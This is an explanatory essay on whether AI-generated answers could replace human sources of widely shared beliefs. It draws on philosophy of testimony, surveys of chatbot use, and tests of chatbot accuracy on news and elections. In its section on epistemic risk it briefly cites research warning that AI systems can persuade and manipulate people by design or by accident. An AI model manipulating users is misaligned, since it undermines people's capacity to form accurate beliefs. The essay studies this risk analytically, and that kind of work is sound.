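# Whether Machine-Generated Content Could Displace Human Sources of Common Belief as Machines Surpass Human Intelligence

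## What common belief is and what it would mean for machines to displace its human sources

A common belief is a belief that most members of a community hold. Most adults believe that smoking causes lung cancer, that the Earth goes round the Sun and that Rome once ruled an empire. Hardly any of them found these things out for themselves. They learned them from teachers, doctors, newspapers or encyclopedias, and those sources relied on other people who had done the measuring or read the archives.

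AI systems are a recent addition to the list of sources. The term covers chatbots, search summaries and software agents that run on a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text from very large amounts of existing text. Millions of people now ask these systems things they used to ask each other or look up, and several companies are trying to build systems that surpass any human expert in knowledge and reasoning. If they succeed, machines might replace people as the source of a community's shared beliefs. That possibility raises a philosophical question about what it is to know something because somebody told you, and several empirical questions about what people do with machines' answers.

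### Common belief and common knowledge

A belief can be common even if nobody who holds it knows that others hold it too. Philosophers and economists use a separate term, common knowledge, for something that everyone knows, that everyone knows everyone knows, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class whose instructor will be late. Each student arrives knowing this but may think that she alone knows it. When one of them says it aloud, nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but every student now knows that the others know, and that they know she knows.

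David Lewis gave the first full philosophical analysis of common knowledge in his book *Convention* (1969), using it to explain how people settle on shared customs, including language. The economist Robert Aumann later defined it mathematically. If E(A) means "everyone in the group knows A", then A is common knowledge when E(A), E(E(A)), E(E(E(A))) and so on are all true. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), Aumann proved that if two people start with the same probabilities for everything, then learn different things, and their resulting probabilities for some event become common knowledge between them, those probabilities must be equal. They can differ if neither person has heard the other's opinion.

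The difference can affect whether people act together. In Michael Chwe's models of collective action, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, four people will each join a revolt only if at least three of them take part. If each talks only to two neighbours, all four know that enough people are willing, but nobody knows that the others know it, so nobody revolts. If three of the four talk to one another, those three revolt.

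People ordinarily get common knowledge from an event they all perceive at the same time and in public. An evening news bulletin gives its audience a belief and also lets them assume that their neighbours heard the same thing. A chatbot that gives a million people the same answer in private conversations can create a common belief without common knowledge, unless the users also know that everyone else is asking the same machine.

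The term "common belief" can mislead because it has two senses. The plain sense, a belief that most people hold, is the one that matters for the question of where beliefs come from. Logicians sometimes use the term to mean that everyone believes something, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on without end. They use "belief" instead of "knowledge" because nothing guarantees that what people hold in this way is true, which is also why Lewis came to regret the phrase "common knowledge".

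### Testimony

Philosophers call learning something by being told it, in speech or in writing, testimony, and they count bus timetables and physics textbooks as examples. *Technohybridism* (2026), a paper on societies in which AI mediates communication, cites C. A. J. Coady on how knowledge depends on testimony, the subject of his 1992 book. The classic argument about dependence on experts is Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). Hardwig begins by listing things he believes without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because of its carburetor. He can imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs but not for all of them, because there is too much evidence, much of it takes years of training to read, and life is short.

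Suppose an expert, A, has evidence for a belief, p, and a layperson, B, does not. B can still have good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p, such as A's having the training and having done the work. For example, a cancer researcher might tell B that laetrile, a substance once promoted as a cancer cure, does not cure cancer. B has not seen the studies and perhaps could not follow them. Hardwig argues that B's belief is still rational, since otherwise people would become less rational as their culture's knowledge grew. He does not count B's reasons as evidence for p, because the case for p is no stronger after B learns about A than it was before. But he adds that it matters little whether we call them evidence, since B's reasons depend on A's either way. A chain of such appeals, where B trusts C and C trusts A, has to end with someone who has the evidence.

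Experts are in the same position toward each other. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper from the early 1980s with 99 authors. The collaboration spent about 50 person-years building and improving equipment and about 50 more collecting data, and one group spent another 60 analysing roughly a third of it. The physicists measured 300,000 events to isolate 47. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the article, and none could have done the experiment alone.

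Some shared beliefs do not depend on testimony, as when people in a town believe it is raining because they looked out of the window. Hardwig also limits his argument to claims for which evidence exists, which excludes matters of taste. But people's beliefs about science, history, medicine and events they did not see come almost entirely from what others tell them. Institutions do some of this telling, as well as individuals. In *Adversarial Social Epistemology for Assemblies of Humans and Large Language Models*, Moldoveanu and Baum (2026) describe public assertions as resting on chains of testimony and inference, on certification by institutions, and on unstated trust.

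### Four roles in the life of a belief

The belief that a certain blood-pressure pill is safe for most adults depends on the work of many people. To discover whether it is safe, doctors give some volunteers the pill and others a dummy pill, and statisticians count who falls ill in each group. Others then record the finding in journal articles, package leaflets, textbooks and news stories. A patient who wonders about the pill gets access to this information through a pharmacist, or a cousin who is a nurse. Sooner or later there is also a dispute, such as when a hospital reports liver damage in a handful of patients, and a regulator or a panel of specialists has to settle whether the pill caused it. Most of the country may correctly believe that the pill is safe, even though almost no patient ever sees the trial data.

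Displacement means that a machine takes over from people the role of giving access to information, writing it, discovering it, or settling disputes about it. Machines can take over one role without taking over the others. For example, a population might get all its medical information from chatbots while doctors still ran every clinical trial.

The change is already visible in how people access information. A search engine returned a ranked list, and the patient had to compare a hospital's page with a newspaper's and decide which to believe. *AI as Part of Self* (2026) describes the move from such lists to systems that search, filter and explain in a single fluent answer. Machines might also draft the leaflet and the encyclopedia entry. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that people now use language models to create entire encyclopedias.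 They also expect future systems to design and run experiments by themselves. For the pill, that would mean choosing the compound, planning the trial and analysing the results, though the trial would still need human participants. Machines could also come to settle disputes, either because the regulator asks an AI system for a verdict on the liver cases and adopts it, or because the public asks a chatbot whether the regulator was right.

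Other writers classify the roles differently. Marchal and colleagues list more possible machine roles, with separate entries for historians, journalists, archivists and educators. *AI Systematically Rewires the Flow of Ideas* (He, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes AI as a producer, a mediator and a receiver of information. Discovery and writing both count as production, and access counts as mediation. None of the four roles matches "receiver", but receiving matters a good deal because AI systems take in what people write before they produce anything.

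Displacement is not bad by definition. For example, a chatbot could displace a pharmacist by correctly explaining the pill's risks at three in the morning, when the pharmacist is unavailable.

### How an AI system produces an answer

A large language model starts as a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In training, a computer has the model predict how passages from a vast collection of text continue. A procedure called backpropagation then works back through the network's layers to calculate how much each parameter contributed to each error. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) traces the procedure's history to work of the 1970s and 1980s. The computer shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats the process an enormous number of times. By the end, the parameters hold a great deal of information about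 the world, which Marchal and colleagues call parametric knowledge. Users get it out by asking questions. Developers also train the model further to shape how it responds. The finished model writes a reply one piece at a time, picking each piece from the continuations that its parameters make likely.

Many systems add retrieval, which means they look up documents, usually on the web, before they answer. The system adds the passages it finds to the user's question and writes its reply using both. This lets a model use facts that appeared after its training ended.

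Both routes lead back largely to what people wrote. A system that answers a question about the pill draws on the leaflet, the journal article and the news stories, but it has not given the pill to anyone. Hila argues that language models reliably pass on information that people have already justified. In Hardwig's terms, the chain of appeals now includes a machine but must still end with the doctors who counted the sick.

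A medical case shows what can happen when a chain of sources ends with no real person. Preprints, which are papers that researchers post before peer review, described an apparently invented disease called "Bixonimania" under the name of a researcher who did not exist. According to *Quo Vadis?* (2026), a paper on scientific discovery and AI, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and ChatGPT all repeated the claim, and so did human researchers who relied on AI output. One case cannot show how often this happens, but it does show that a false source can pass through several companies' systems and into the work of experts who ought to have caught it.

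Hila's claim is weaker where reasoning alone can settle a question. A proof requires no human subjects, and if every step follows, the theorem holds whoever wrote it. These are also the fields where machines have advanced furthest. Programs beat the best human players at chess and Go, and *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) observes that a correct solution, or even a dissertation, is no longer enough to show what a student has learned. But when the answer depends on a clinical trial, a witness or an archive, a system that reasons better than any doctor can still be wrong because the documents it read were wrong.

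### The concern, step by step

The worry about displacement concerns what happens when very many people use such systems for a long time. It has six steps.

1. People rely on AI systems for answers that they used to get from other people.
2. They defer to the systems, which means that they adopt an answer because the system gave it, without judging the reasons themselves.
3. Their beliefs change as a result.
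4. People produce less knowledge of their own, because fewer others come to them for it and because they get less practice.
5. Answers converge, since many people consult a few similar systems.
6. People can no longer check what the machines tell them.

Each step has its own literature. On deference, *AI as Part of Self* argues that a user who treats a chatbot as an oracle lets it decide whom to believe, which is a bigger concession than letting a machine remember phone numbers. There is some early evidence for the fourth step. *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (2026) cites research that found falling participation in online knowledge communities, and Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model an extreme case in which the knowledge useful to a whole community disappears. The last two steps correspond to "belief homogenization" and "unauditable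 authority", two of the threats listed in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026).

The steps could plausibly happen in this order, but none makes the next inevitable. A person can rely on a chatbot every day for recipes without deferring to it on anything important. Someone who defers completely may end up believing exactly what a good doctor would have told her, so that only the source of her belief has changed. Answers could converge while human research went on as before. The fourth step deserves particular attention because, if the machines depend on what people write, a fall in human writing will eventually affect them too. *AI Contagion in Social Networks* describes the resulting loop, in which AI systems influence a society's beliefs and then learn from them, so errors may accumulate over successive rounds.

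*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest recent statement of the concern. Its 30 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a founder of modern AI research, and David Rand and Gordon Pennycook, who study why people believe misinformation. The paper defines epistemic risks as risks to humanity's collective capacity to form accurate beliefs, reason well and keep its information environment healthy, and it identifies three mechanisms. First, AI can persuade and manipulate people, by design or by accident. Second, people can hand over their thinking to AI in a different way than earlier technologies allowed, which the paper calls cognitive offloading, and their own abilities may decline as a result. Third, feedback loops between people and machines, or between machines, can narrow the range of ideas that both draw on.

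The authors expect these mechanisms to strengthen one another, and they leave the outcome more open than the six-step chain does. They think the loops are already making ideas more uniform but might also split people into separate groups, which is nearly the opposite of step five. They also think AI could improve human reasoning on an unprecedented scale, though not by default.

The concern is older than their paper. In *AI and Epistemic Risk*, Hendrix (2024) interviewed John Wihbey, a professor at Northeastern University, about his paper on the subject and the dangers for democracy. Hila warned the same year that reliable machine answers would remove people's incentive to understand things. Marchal and colleagues, who work for AI developers at Google DeepMind and Google Research, share some of the worry. They fear that critical review of AI systems by human peers could become obsolete.

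That fear is about the sixth step, and it is the hardest to assess because it does not depend on the machines being wrong. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* argues that a community which depends entirely on systems it cannot question, replace or govern has lost a form of intellectual autonomy, however reliable those systems are. Doctors can check one another, which weakens the objection that laypeople lost that autonomy long ago because, by Hardwig's account, they cannot check their doctors. When a patient takes a cardiologist's word about the pill, a second cardiologist can read the trial and object, and that is partly why the patient's trust is reasonable. If the machines came to know more than every cardiologist, perhaps only another machine could object.

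## How much people now rely on AI systems for information

Reliance is the first of the six steps and the easiest to measure, because pollsters can ask people what they use AI systems for. Use has grown quickly since 2024, much more for general questions than for news. Most users cite speed and ease as a reason, while far fewer say that AI gives them more reliable information than other sources do.

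### Three years of one survey

The best comparison over time comes from the *Generative AI and News Report 2026* by the Reuters Institute, a centre at the University of Oxford that studies journalism. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 18,921 people online between 14 August and 28 September 2026, roughly 2,000 in each of nine countries. Comparisons with earlier years cover only Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, because Australia, Finland and Norway were new in 2026, as the Portuguese news site ECO noted in *Só 8% das pessoas usam IA para notícias*.

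The survey covers "generative AI", which means systems that produce text, images or other media, including chatbots. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) gives the latest averages for the six countries. Some of the earlier averages come from the Reuters Institute's *Gen AI and News Report 2025* (2025), which Simon wrote with two co-authors.

| Share of respondents who, in the last week, used generative AI | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
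|---|---|---|---|
| for any purpose | 18% | 34% | 51% |
| to get information | 11% | 24% | 38% |
| to answer factual questions | 6% | 11% | 18% |
| for news | 3% | 6% | 9% |

The average share of people using AI to get information more than tripled in two years, and average daily use for any purpose rose faster, from 7% to 28%. Weekly use for any purpose varied widely across all nine countries, from 42% in the United Kingdom to 68% in Argentina, according to the Argentine news channel C5N (2026).

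"Getting information" is a broad category. When Simon and his colleagues asked for details, 24% of respondents said they had used AI to research a topic in the last week, 20% to ask for advice and 18% to ask factual questions. Some of these uses have little to do with common belief. Someone who asks how to word a difficult email to her landlord learns about her own situation, but if she asks whether a vaccine is safe, she may form a belief that millions of others share. The 38% therefore overstates how many people get widely shared beliefs from machines in a given week, though the survey doesn't measure by how much.

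### Answers that people did not ask a machine for

Many people also get AI answers without choosing to. Search engines such as Google and Bing now place a machine-written answer above their list of links, and 57% of respondents across the nine countries had seen or used one in the last week. ECO reported that seven in ten had come across AI in a service they were using for another purpose. Besides search engines, they mostly encountered it on phones and computers (25%) and in social media or messaging apps (21%).

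American figures are similar. According to *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* (2025), by the US polling organisation Pew Research Center, 65% of US adults came across these summaries at least sometimes, and 45% did so often or extremely often. Among people who had seen them, 53% had at least some trust in the information, but only 6% trusted it a lot. Pew ran another survey in February 2026, in which 60% of adults read the summaries, according to *Pew 2026* (2026), a digest of the results by the marketing agency Digital Applied. This doesn't mean that exposure fell, because people can come across a summary without reading it.

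This exposure matters because people can pick up beliefs from a search summary without deciding to consult an AI system. Someone who tells a pollster that they never use AI may have read an AI-generated answer the same day. But the 57% includes people who saw a summary and scrolled past it, so it is an upper limit on how many learned something from one that week, at least among people who recognized the summaries as AI-generated.

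### News

YouGov questioned nearly 100,000 people online in 48 markets in January and February 2026 for the Reuters Institute's annual Digital News Report. According to the report's chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), an average of 10% used AI chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, but only 1% called AI their main source of news. By comparison, Tobitt (2026) reported in *Publishing trends for 2026* that 52% got news from television and 51% from news websites and apps. Tobitt also reported that chatbot use for news had not changed over the year in the United Kingdom or the United States. The growth came largely from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America, and from southern and eastern Europe.

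Chatbot use for news is highest among people who already follow the news closely. About 18% of the heaviest news consumers use chatbots this way, compared with 7% of people who get news once a day. Use is also higher among the young, at 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. For now, chatbots are mostly an extra source for people who already have several. They would have a greater effect on people with no other source, but few such people use them for news yet.

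The Digital News Report also found that only 20% of respondents trust news from AI chatbots, while 37% say they trust most news most of the time. Among people who use chatbots for news, 44% trust the news they provide, compared with 17% of everyone else. The overall figure is closer to the lower one because about nine in ten people do not use chatbots for news.

The gap in trust between users and non-users could arise because people who already trust chatbots are more likely to use them, or because people come to trust chatbots by using them. The Reuters Institute leans towards the first explanation, because asking a chatbot for news is still a deliberate choice, whereas people run into news on social media whether they trust it or not. A survey that questions each person only once cannot show which explanation is right. If use creates trust, overall trust should rise as chatbots spread,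 but if trust has to come first, growth in use should slow once the people inclined to trust chatbots have all adopted them.

The figure was much higher in the nine-country survey later in the year, where 72% of people who used AI for news trusted the answers. Trust probably did not jump between winter and autumn, since the two surveys cover different countries, and people may well trust the answers they have received themselves while doubting news from chatbots in general.

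### How many users open the sources

Chatbots often link to the articles behind an answer, so users can check whether the articles support it. The Reuters Institute asked people in 27 markets how often they click through to the original news source. Only 4% said "always" or "often" for AI chatbots, compared with 19% for search engines and 17% for social media.

A little under half of the people who get news from chatbots say that they regularly open the source. The 4% figure is a share of all respondents across the 27 markets, and only 9% of respondents use chatbots for news, so the share among users is about four in nine. Because the published figures are rounded to whole numbers, the true share could be anywhere from about 37% to 53%. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* puts the 4% next to the 44% of active users who trust AI news in its list of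 key points, which makes it look as if only one user in twenty-five checks the source.

The comparison with search engines needs the same correction. Far more people use search than chatbots for news, so the gap between 19% and 4% does not mean that a typical search user clicks more often than a typical chatbot user. To find that out, one would have to divide the 19% by the share of people who use search for news.

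Among people who open the source, 51% of chatbot users do so because they want more detail, compared with 59% of search users and 60% of social media users. Chatbot users are more likely than the others to be verifying the news or finding out more about where it came from, which is some evidence that they don't believe whatever they read. Still, roughly half of chatbot users say they do not regularly open the source, and people tend to overstate how often they do things that sound responsible.

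### Why people turn to AI

People are already switching to AI for information, but few users say they do so because machines know more than people. In the nine-country survey, 64% of users said they used AI because it gave them an answer faster and more easily, and 56% because they could interact with it in ordinary language. Only 21% said they got more reliable information from AI than from other sources. Simon concludes that people see these systems mainly as a way to reduce friction. His article describes speed and ease as the main reason that 64% chose, but the three shares add up to 141%, so respondents must have been able to choose more than one. The figures show how many people mentioned each reason, not how much it mattered to them.

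Of those who used AI to answer factual questions, 75% trusted the answers, as did 76% of those who asked for advice. Someone who thinks a chatbot is about as reliable as an encyclopedia may prefer it because it is quicker, but a quick answer is of little use to someone who expects it to be wrong. Most plausibly, people choose the most convenient source among those they consider reliable enough.

People who use chatbots for news give slightly different reasons. In the Digital News Report, the most common was wanting more depth or explanation (42%), just ahead of speed (39%), and 35% valued the sense that they could get an answer to any question. These reasons come closer to the idea that the machine knows more. A reader who does not know what a bond yield is can ask a chatbot to explain it and then ask follow-up questions, which a newspaper article cannot answer. But a reader can want this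 without thinking that the chatbot understands the economy better than the journalist does.

All this weakens the link between displacement and superhuman intelligence. If convenience draws people to AI systems, reliance can keep growing even if machines never surpass human experts. Human sources might not win users back by being more accurate, unless people noticed the difference and cared enough to wait longer for an answer. A machine that plainly surpassed the experts would give people another reason to switch. About a fifth of users already give that reason, as do 27% in Argentina.

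So far, people who use AI systems have mostly cut back on another machine, the search engine. When AI users were asked whether they now use other services more or less, the share who reported using search engines less exceeded the share who reported using them more by 13 percentage points. For news websites, the difference was only 3 points. Moving from a search engine to a chatbot does not replace asking a person, though it leaves more of the choice between sources to the machine.

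### Americans, their health and the midterm elections

The Reuters Institute surveys many countries but recruits its respondents from online panels. Pew invites residents of randomly selected US home addresses to join its panel, which gives nearly every US adult some chance of being selected. Pew's results therefore provide a check on the Reuters Institute's US findings.

Guskin and Schreier (2026) reported in *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* that 49% of US adults had used a chatbot by February 2026, up from 33% in 2024. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 42% of all US adults used chatbots to search for information, 20% to get medical advice, 20% to get information on diet and fitness, and 13% to get news.

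NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), a story on the US midterm elections, misreports the 42% who use chatbots to look for information as a share of chatbot users. It is a share of all adults. Only 49% of adults use chatbots at all, so about 86% of chatbot users look for information with them, rather than the minority that NPR's version implies.

NPR reported that Adam Johnson, a 40-year-old graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT, describing his values and comparing the candidates. Other voters told NPR that they relied on chatbots for minor local races, which newspapers barely cover. Chatbots may not be displacing human sources in these races, since there are hardly any, but they also have less human reporting to draw on.

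*Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 8% of American adults were using chatbots for information about the elections, based on a survey of 5,273 adults conducted between 12 and 18 October 2026. The share was 11% among adults under 50 and 4% among older adults. Of those who used chatbots this way, three quarters looked up where candidates stood on the issues, and 40%, or about 3% of all American adults, asked for suggestions about how to vote.

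The gap between general use and use for public affairs also appears in news. Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* (2025) reports an August 2025 survey of 5,153 adults, in which 2% said they often got news from chatbots, 7% sometimes, 16% rarely and 75% never. Fewer than 1% preferred chatbots to other sources of news. Among those who got news from chatbots, a third found it difficult to tell what was true, 24% found it easy, and the rest were not sure. About half had at least sometimes seen news there that they thought was inaccurate. The youngest adults were the most likely to report this (59%) and people over 65 the least likely (36%), which could mean that younger people meet more errors or notice more of them.

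### How far to believe the surveys

All these figures depend on what people remember and are willing to tell a pollster. Some people also do not know that an answer they read came from a machine. In Pew's survey on search summaries, 13% of adults could not say how often they saw them.

Small differences in a question can also produce large differences in the result. A quarter of US adults told Pew in August 2025 that they got news from chatbots at least rarely. Six months later, only 13% said they used chatbots to get news. The questions probably account for the gap, since use is unlikely to have halved while the number of chatbot users was rising. The first question offered "rarely" as an answer, which people may have picked if they could recall even one occasion, while the second presented news as one item in a list of purposes.

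The way respondents were recruited may also distort the figures. YouGov fills quotas so that its respondents match the population in age, gender, region, education and political orientation, but it does not select them at random. Nobody can therefore calculate an ordinary margin of error, and the Reuters Institute treats differences of two percentage points or less as meaningless. Such samples also miss people who are rarely online. American figures suggest that the effect may be considerable. The Reuters Institute found that 49% of its American respondents had used generative AI in the last week, and 12% had used it for news. Pew found almost the same shares for people who *ever* use a chatbot, 49% for any purpose and 13% for news, although weekly users should be considerably fewer. Real growth between February and September and the wider definition of generative AI may partly explain the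 similarity, but the online panel probably also contains a larger share of keen AI users than the country does.

The trend is more certain than the levels because YouGov used much the same method each year. A panel that leaned towards AI users would have inflated the figures in all three years, so the rise from 11% to 38% could be an illusion only if that lean became far stronger in two years.

Records of actual conversations would not depend on people's memory, but one company's logs cover only its own users. Researchers also can't tell from them whether a person believed the answer or whom she would have asked instead.

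### Which roles machines have taken over

Of the four roles, the surveys record a large change only in access. Even there, people use machines more as an addition to human sources than as a replacement for them.

People's opinions and behaviour differ most clearly on machine writing. In the nine countries, only 12% of people are comfortable with news produced entirely by AI, and 19% if a human supervises it. The figure is 45% for news that a journalist produces with some help from AI and 67% for news produced entirely by a journalist. In the six countries with earlier data, comfort with fully human news rose from 58% in 2024 to 64% in 2026, while comfort with fully automated news stayed between 12% and 14%. Young adults are more comfortable with automated news than people over 55 (22% against 7%), but 68% of both groups are comfortable with human journalism. Yet more than half of the same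 respondents had seen a machine-written answer in a search engine that week. People may object to news written by AI and still accept an AI-written summary of the news.

Public surveys can show almost nothing about how much people rely on discoveries made by AI, because a patient who takes a new drug cannot tell whether a chemist or a program found it. Respondents are optimistic about scientists using AI, but that optimism is about human researchers with a new tool.

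Early signs suggest that some people ask machines to settle disputes. The Reuters Institute's 45-market comparison found that a third of people who use chatbots for news, or roughly 3% of the public, have asked one to assess how reliable a news source is. Among Americans who used chatbots for information about the midterms, 71%, or roughly 6% of American adults, wanted to check something they had heard or read elsewhere. Asking a chatbot to judge a news source ranks especially high among chatbot uses in Hong Kong and Turkey, where the press is less free, and in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low. If people do come to rely on machines to judge what the press reports, this may happen first in places where they already doubt the press.

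## When a machine's answer is a good reason to believe something

Most people who put factual questions to AI systems trust the answers. Whether they should depends on more than how often the machine is right. Suppose Maria asks a chatbot whether she can drink grapefruit juice with her blood-pressure pill, and defers to its answer. The argument that she does well to defer has four premises:

1. The machine is more reliable than she is on such questions.
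2. She can tell that it is.
3. Its errors are independent of those of her other sources.
4. Her deferring costs nobody else anything.

A numerical example shows how strong the argument can be. Suppose Maria and the machine answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions. She gets 70% right, the machine gets 95% right, and their errors are independent. Both are then right on 665 questions and both are wrong on 15. Only the machine is right on 285, and only Maria is right on 35. They therefore disagree on 320 questions, and the machine is right on about 89% of those.

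If Maria compromised by keeping her own answer in a random half of the disagreements, she would get about 825 answers right, instead of the 950 she would get by always following the machine. She could beat 950 only if she had some way to tell which 35 disagreements she was right about. Her own opinion still helps her decide how confident to be, because when she and the machine agree, their answer is right 98% of the time (665 out of 680).

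### How accurate the answers are

The 95% in the example is an assumption, but several organisations have tested how accurate real answers are. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes a test that the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025, and rated 2,709 answers.

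They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, but that figure covers several kinds of fault. The most common was sourcing (31%), which includes citing a page that does not support the claim. Accuracy was a significant problem in 20% of answers, the figure closest to what Maria needs to know. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, far more than the others, because of its sourcing. On accuracy, all four assistants had significant problems in 18% to 22% of answers.

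The results may have been harsher because the journalists asked each assistant to use their own broadcaster's reporting where possible, which few ordinary users would do, and because they were judging how a product that competes for their audience had used their work. But some mistakes were hard to excuse. In late May 2025, Copilot named Francis as the current Pope and gave the date of his death in the same answer.

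The assistants had improved since an earlier BBC study. When the EBU compared only the BBC's results, the share of answers with any significant problem fell from 51% to 37% in about six months, and the share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%.

Newer tests cover later models. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions, in six languages, about details in that day's BBC News. For its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims then spreading online. NewsGuard also worked with NPR, a US broadcaster, on *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), which used 30 questions based on falsehoods from Russia, China and Iran.

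Two more tests concerned the US midterm elections. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports on a test in which the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) asked seven chatbots real voters' questions. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports on a test of four chatbots run by Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models.

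| Test | Date | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC | May–June 2025 | significant accuracy problem | 20% |
| NewsGuard | January 2026 | repeating a false claim | over 28% |
| Suzgun and colleagues | February 2026 | choosing a wrong option out of five | 4% to 31%, depending on the chatbot |
| Forum AI, in Bloomberg | published May 2026 | at least one factual error in an answer about elections | nearly 36% |
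| NPR with NewsGuard | July 2026 | not clearly debunking a falsehood | about 25% |
| IFPG, in NPR | October 2026 | at least one clear factual error | 5.1% |

The rates cannot be averaged or read as a trend, because the testers asked different questions and counted different faults. NewsGuard, for example, picks claims that are already fooling people, so its questions are harder than the ones people usually ask.

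Forum AI's two election tests are the hardest to reconcile. *Introducing NewsBench*, about the spring test, gives a 90% chance that an answer about the midterms is flawed, counting partisan lean and citations of foreign state-controlled media as well as factual errors. Forum AI repeated the test in the autumn with eight models and found errors in nearly 40% of answers, but Infobae's *Casi el 40% de las respuestas de chatbots sobre las elecciones* (2026) notes that the news agency behind the story did not report how many questions the company asked or how it scored the answers.

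IFPG's average was low, but the products differed widely. On questions about how to vote, Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that IFPG had run part of the test through a programming interface where some safeguards may have been off. IFPG replied that it had compared the interface with the public website and got similar results.

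Accuracy also depends on how and in what language people ask. Four of the six chatbots that Suzgun and colleagues tested got more than 90% of the questions right, but accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points on average in a follow-up test without the five answer options. Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, found that chatbots repeated pro-China falsehoods 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English.

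The Hindi errors came mostly from retrieval. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), an article by two of the researchers, describes asking the chatbot what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi report gave 7%, but the chatbot found an English-language site that gave 10% to 12%, and answered 10%. Across all languages, more than 70% of the errors happened because the chatbot found the wrong source or no relevant one.

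The same researchers also added a false detail to some of the questions. Accuracy among the four chatbots they tested this way fell from between 88% and 96% to between 19% and 70%. That is a serious weakness in an adviser to novices, who are the most likely to get a detail wrong in a question.

None of these tests measured how well ordinary people would do on the same questions, although the argument for deference compares the machine with Maria. If she has looked nothing up, the machine will usually be more accurate. Few Americans, for example, know offhand when they must request a mail ballot. It is fairer to compare the machine's answer with what Maria would believe after consulting the source she would otherwise have used. According to Infobae, Gemini told a tester that Pennsylvania's deadline for requesting a mail ballot was 3 November, a week after the real one. A voter who had read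 the state's election website would have known the correct date.

NPR did compare chatbots with search engines. It looked at the worst failures, meaning cases where a chatbot did not challenge a falsehood at all, or where every relevant link on the first page of search results repeated it. Chatbots failed less often than the search results, while the AI summaries above those results failed more often. So Maria may have good reason to prefer a chatbot to a page of links on one question, and an official website to both on another.

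### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

Suppose the machine is more reliable than Maria. Should its answer replace her own reasons or only be added to them? Linda Zagzebski argues for replacement in *Epistemic Authority* (2012), which deals with human authorities. She adapts the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that a legitimate political authority's orders replace a citizen's own reasons about what to do. In Zagzebski's version, the fact that an authority believes something replaces a layperson's other reasons for and against believing it. The layperson must first judge conscientiously that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by working it out herself.

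The numerical example supports this view. If Maria weighs the machine's answer against her own reasons, she will sometimes overrule it, and when she does she has only an 11% chance of being right. She may feel sure in those cases, but people often feel sure when they are wrong.

Jennifer Lackey objects that someone who has set her own reasons aside has no way to notice that an authority is badly wrong. In *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018), she proposes treating experts as advisers, whose word is evidence to weigh with other evidence. Her later paper *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021) considers experts who exploit the people who trust them. If the expert's word replaced the victim's own reasons, the victim would lose her grounds for suspicion when she most needed them.

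Zagzebski can reply that the layperson may stop trusting the authority once she has reason to think it is unreliable. But often the only sign of unreliability is that the authority has said something the layperson has good reason to think false, and she was supposed to set those reasons aside.

Two NASA astronauts spent more than nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days. When a journalist in the EBU test asked Gemini why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, the answer was that they had not been, and that the user might be thinking of a science-fiction film. A user who let this answer replace her own reasons would have given up a true belief.

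The arithmetic is also a reason to trust her memory. Suppose Maria is right 99% of the time about events that she remembers following in the news for months, and the machine is right 95% of the time. When they disagree about such an event, the machine is right only 16% of the time. The 89% figure holds only where Maria has no special evidence of her own, and she needs some judgment to recognise when she does. Lackey's view therefore suits current chatbots better than Zagzebski's, which becomes more attractive as the machine's lead grows and as fewer questions remain on which a layperson has evidence that the machine lacks.

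### How a novice can tell

Even if the machine is more reliable than Maria, she needs some way to know that. Alvin Goldman described the general problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). A novice who hears two experts disagree cannot judge their claims directly, because if she could, she would not need them. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence she might use instead: the experts' arguments, whether other experts agree, the experts' credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records. Some of these are much more useful than others when the expert is a machine whose reasoning no human can follow.

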